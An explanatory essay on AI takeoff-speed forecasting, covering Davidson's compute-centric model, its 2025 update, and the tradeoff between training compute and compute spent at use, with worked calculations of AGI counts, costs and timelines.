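A 2025 update to the FTM used newer data, in which effective compute in training runs had grown about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. It also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the training requirement to 2e32 FLOP. The central-case date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2028. At the website's runtime requirement, the training hardware could then run about 1.2 billion AGIs, so runtime compute would still not limit research.

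A further problem, raised in a discussion of the update, is that training uses only a small part of a company's compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. A developer may therefore have far more hardware for running AGIs than the training run alone suggests, although experiments and customers also need it. But the developer also needs a total budget much larger than the price of the training run, so AGI could arrive later than in the update's central case.

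Epoch AI has since built GATE, a larger economic model of AI automation. In *Comments from Ryan*, a short review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt thought it showed better than earlier models how investors spend AI's earnings on more chip factories. Davidson had been deliberately cautious about this part of the economy, which matters most when a shortage of chips holds back automation. Epoch AI recommends GATE for general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

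Another later model forecasts when AI could do all the coding at an AI company. It uses the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding would take. It then combines human and AI labour using the same kind of production function as the FTM. Because it covers only one occupation, it requires far fewer AI copies than a forecast for the whole economy.

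Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion begins after the supply problem has been solved, with AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. For a company with 1,000 researchers (an illustrative number), that is as much labour as 900,000 AGIs working at human speed. If each AGI needs 1e16 FLOP/s, the hardware from a 1e28 FLOP training run could supply only a ninth of that labour, while the hardware from a 1e29 FLOP run would be just enough.

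From then on, Forethought holds total compute constant. Better software increases the supply of AI labour, but the compute for experiments stays fixed. If researchers can't make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, additional AI copies will eventually add little, even when they cost almost nothing to run.

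## Replacing training with more computing at use

A developer can use extra computing to run more copies of an AI or to get better work from a weaker one. The弱er AI can think for longer, or it can try a problem many times and the developer can keep the best answer. Under this training-runtime tradeoff, an AI from a smaller training run can match one from a larger run if the developer uses more computing on each task.

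Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. In 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding the right answer. If a program can reliably identify the right answer, 100 attempts by this model are as good as one attempt by a model that solves the problem 87% of the time.

The gain is much smaller if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about two right answers and five wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random is right only about 29% of the time. Further attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Extra attempts also don't help a model that can't solve the problem at all, however good the checker is.

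### The evidence in 2023

Davidson relied on a few early results, including OpenAI's finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He also cited Jones (2021) and three systems that gained from extra computing at use: AlphaCode and Codex, which write programs, and WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web.

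Running a model 30 times larger takes about 30 times as much compute, so in the OpenAI result, generating 100 solutions with the small model took only about 3.3 times as much compute as generating one with the large model, plus the compute needed to check them. Training the large model would take 30 times as much compute on the same data, or 900 times as much if the data grew with the model. The developer therefore saves between 1.5 and 3 orders of magnitude of training compute in exchange for using about half an order of magnitude more when the model is run. Maths is a favourable case, though, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

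Other techniques required more extra compute at use for the same saving in training. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos 2023) surveyed several of them for Epoch AI. Generating many answers and filtering them saved 1 OOM of training compute but required 1.5 OOMs more at use, or about 32 times as much. At low levels of performance, Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores possible moves before choosing one, saved 1 OOM of training compute but required 1.6 OOMs more at use. The tradeoff reversed at higher levels. Combining techniques could extend the tradeoff to 2 or 3 OOMs.

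Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. For example, training a smaller model on more data could cut running costs by 0.7 OOMs (about fivefold) while raising training costs by 1.2 OOMs (about 16-fold). This saves money only if the company would otherwise spend more than about 19 times as much on running the model as on training it. Villalobos judged that the language models of 2023 were already designed to be cheap to run. Developers therefore probably had access to more capable versions that cost too much to offer the public.

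### Davidson's exchange rates

Davidson gives two examples of how the tradeoff might work for AGI. In one, a training run is 10 times too small, and the developer makes up for it by giving the AI 100 times the thinking time. In the other, the training run uses 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of his best guess for what AGI requires. The developer then runs the resulting AI on enough hardware for 100 billion AGIs and gets the work of 1 billion AGIs.

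The first example requires 2 OOMs more thinking time for each OOM of training saved, while the second requires only 1 OOM more compute. Part of the difference is that a smaller model uses less compute for each step of thought. By the formula based on model size, a training run 10 times smaller produces a model about 3.2 times smaller. Thinking for 100 times as long then takes about 32 times the compute, or 1.5 OOMs, which is the rate Villalobos gives for repeated sampling. This is still more than the 1 OOM in the second example.

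The 100 billion in that example is also the number of AGIs that the hardware from a four-month, 1e34 FLOP training run could run. A smaller training run therefore reduces output in two ways: the developer has less hardware, and the hardware does less work because the AI is weaker. In symbols:

output = H ÷ s^(1 + e)

Here H is the number of AGIs that the hardware from a full-sized training run could run, s is how many times smaller the actual run is, and e is the number of OOMs of compute at use that replace one OOM of training. With Davidson's best guesses, H is 10 trillion, which gives:

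| Training run, compared with the AGI requirement | AGIs' worth of hardware | Output at 1 OOM per OOM | Output at 1.5 OOMs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times smaller | 1 trillion | 100 billion AGIs | 32 billion AGIs |
| 100 times smaller | 100 billion | 1 billion AGIs | 100 million AGIs |
| 1,000 times smaller | 10 billion | 10 million AGIs | 320,000 AGIs |

Davidson thought the tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and possibly more. The table makes this plausible for AI software research, which employed only tens of thousands of people. Replacing about 3 billion workers is harder. If the world has 10 times as much hardware as the training run used, AIs from a run 100 times too small could do the work of 10 billion AGIs at the generous rate, but only 1 billion at the less generous one.

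These savings depend on starting with an enormous number of copies. The 2025 update, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, uses a training requirement of 2e32 FLOP. With that requirement and 1e16 FLOP/s per AGI, H falls from 10 trillion to 2 billion. A training run 100 times too small then gives the work of only 20,000 to 200,000 AGIs, which could matter a lot for AI research but would be tiny compared with the world's workforce.

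### Effects on the forecast

To include the tradeoff, the FTM needs a rate at which extra computing at use replaces training, and a cap on how much it can replace. Davidson found that including the tradeoff brought his best-guess timelines forward by about 5 years. At his average growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, that is equivalent to reducing the training compute required by about 2.5 OOMs. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as the 2025 update assumes, the same reduction brings timelines forward by only about 2.3 years.

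The cap was only the seventh most important parameter for takeoff speed. This makes sense because the tradeoff can bring forward both the start and the end of takeoff. If AI reaches both the 20% and 100% marks five years sooner, takeoff lasts just as long.

The tradeoff also means that full automation could come before AGI. When Davidson estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence, he defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks without using the tradeoff. A weaker AI given enough extra computing on each task could replace all human workers before anyone trains an AI that meets this definition.

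In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, David Schneider-Joseph reviewed a draft in which the tradeoff was "currently turned off in the model" and rated this a high-severity problem. His reasons were that the results were very sensitive to the tradeoff and that there was a strong case that developers would use it in practice. Davidson credits him by name for the review's suggestions on how to validate the model.

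The published results seem to differ in whether they include the tradeoff. Davidson says including it shortens his best-guess timelines, which implies the basic best-guess run leaves it out. The Monte Carlo analysis seems to include it, because he partly attributes its 2043 median to using abundant runtime compute. At least some of the sensitivity tests must include it too, since they vary the cap.

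Davidson thought the experiments supported a tradeoff of a few OOMs, but that theory seemed to allow it to continue almost indefinitely. Schneider-Joseph saw no conflict between theory and experiment, because he had worked out a theoretical model in which the tradeoff stops after about 3 OOMs. The unreliable checker described above is a simple example of how such a limit can arise. A cap of 3 OOMs also fits the range in Villalobos's survey, although better techniques could raise it.

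Schneider-Joseph also points out that artificial networks can process steps in sequence faster than brains do. This makes long thinking more practical, so they have more room to use the tradeoff. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, it can do 100 times the thinking in the same amount of time, though all that computing still costs money.

### AI that is expensive at first

Davidson prices a brain's worth of computing at $10 an hour, so using 100 times as much costs $1,000 an hour. If the model is 3.2 times smaller because its training run was 10 times smaller, the price falls to about $320 an hour. Few employers would pay that for ordinary office work, though an AI company might pay it for research. AI could therefore become able to do human-level work early but be too expensive for most uses.

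In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson accepts that AI may be very expensive to run when it can first do a valuable task, and that the price may then fall. In that case, he thinks it makes more sense to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the work. The footnote points to a separate model, which appears to be the tradeoff model in the study's section on sensitivity tests. In that model, runtime compute left over after automating a task can make up for too little training compute, so software research is fully automated much earlier.

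In a model like this, the price of an hour of AI work falls as training runs grow. The AI that costs $320 an hour is that expensive because its training run was 10 times too small. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer can afford the full-sized run about 11 months later. The new AI doesn't need the extra thinking, so an hour of its work costs $10 even if the price of computing hasn't changed. At Davidson's slower rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (about threefold) a year, the wait is two years.

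AGI-level work is much more likely to be expensive at first if AGI is relatively easy to train. Suppose the training run costs $10 billion, as in the earlier table of prices, but is 100 times too small. Each dollar then buys 100 times less effective compute than if $10 billion bought a full-sized run. At the generous exchange rate, each unit of compute also does 100 times less work, so an hour of AGI-level work costs 10,000 times more. That hour still costs only 0.4 cents if the training requirement is 1e36 FLOP, but it costs $36 if the requirement is 1e32 and $360 if it is 1e31.

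Some new abilities may never go through a period when they are expensive to run. Davidson points out that the first algorithm to achieve something often uses orders of magnitude less compute than older algorithms would need. In his chess example, researchers compared Fritz, a program from 1998, with the 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish reached levels of play that Fritz could have matched only with more than 10 orders of magnitude of extra compute, so nobody in 1998 could have reached them by running Fritz for longer.

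### Reasoning models and falling prices

Before the study came out, Schneider-Joseph wrote that a new trick based on "chain of thought" might soon lead to a rapid takeoff. Chain of thought means having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Schneider-Joseph considered this a qualitative advance that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture. Companies later trained reasoning models to work through problems this way. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* named OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among the reasons more people in AI had come to expect AGI within a few years. It predicted that the best reasoning models at the end of 2025 would be expensive and still make obvious mistakes.

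The update also cites RE-Bench, a test METR published in November 2024 that compares AI systems with human experts on research engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview matched the scores of people who had worked for about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. A developer could have spent about 10 times as much on computing before the AI cost as much as the people.

But spending more would not necessarily have helped the AI do longer tasks. On RE-Bench, people's scores improved much more with extra time than the AI systems' scores did. This supports Davidson's original assumption that AI able to do a task will usually do it more cheaply than a person. Their limited ability to use the extra time held those models back on longer research tasks. The result covers one set of technical tasks and models from late 2024, so it doesn't show how well later reasoning models use extra computing.

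Software improvements also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. In the chess comparison, Stockfish could match Fritz with 100 times less computing when Fritz examined 100,000 positions, and with about 500 times less when Fritz examined 10 million. Over 23 years, the computing needed for the same level of play therefore halved every 3.5 years in the first case and every 2.6 years in the second.

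Progress in AI has been much faster. The 2025 update uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year algorithms become about 3 times as efficient and hardware delivers 35% to 60% more computing per dollar. If better algorithms reduce the cost of running AI as much as the cost of training it, the price of a given level of ability falls 4- to 5-fold each year. An AI that costs $1,000 an hour would then cost $10 about three years later. With the slower improvements Davidson expected in 2023, that drop would take more than eight years.

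These calculations may be too optimistic, because the 3-fold figure is for training. If better algorithms make AI only 1.7 times cheaper to run each year, as they would if model size and training data shrank equally, the fall from $1,000 to $10 would take about five years. But developers also have ways to make an existing model cheaper to run. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists these as a source of AI progress separate from better training algorithms. They could make the price fall faster even if they don't reduce the cost of training.

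Even as computing gets cheaper, the supply of hardware is still limited. The 2025 update estimates that after about 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train the next generation of AI, and about as much again to serve customers. If every task took 100 times as much computing, the hardware serving customers could handle only a hundredth as many tasks.
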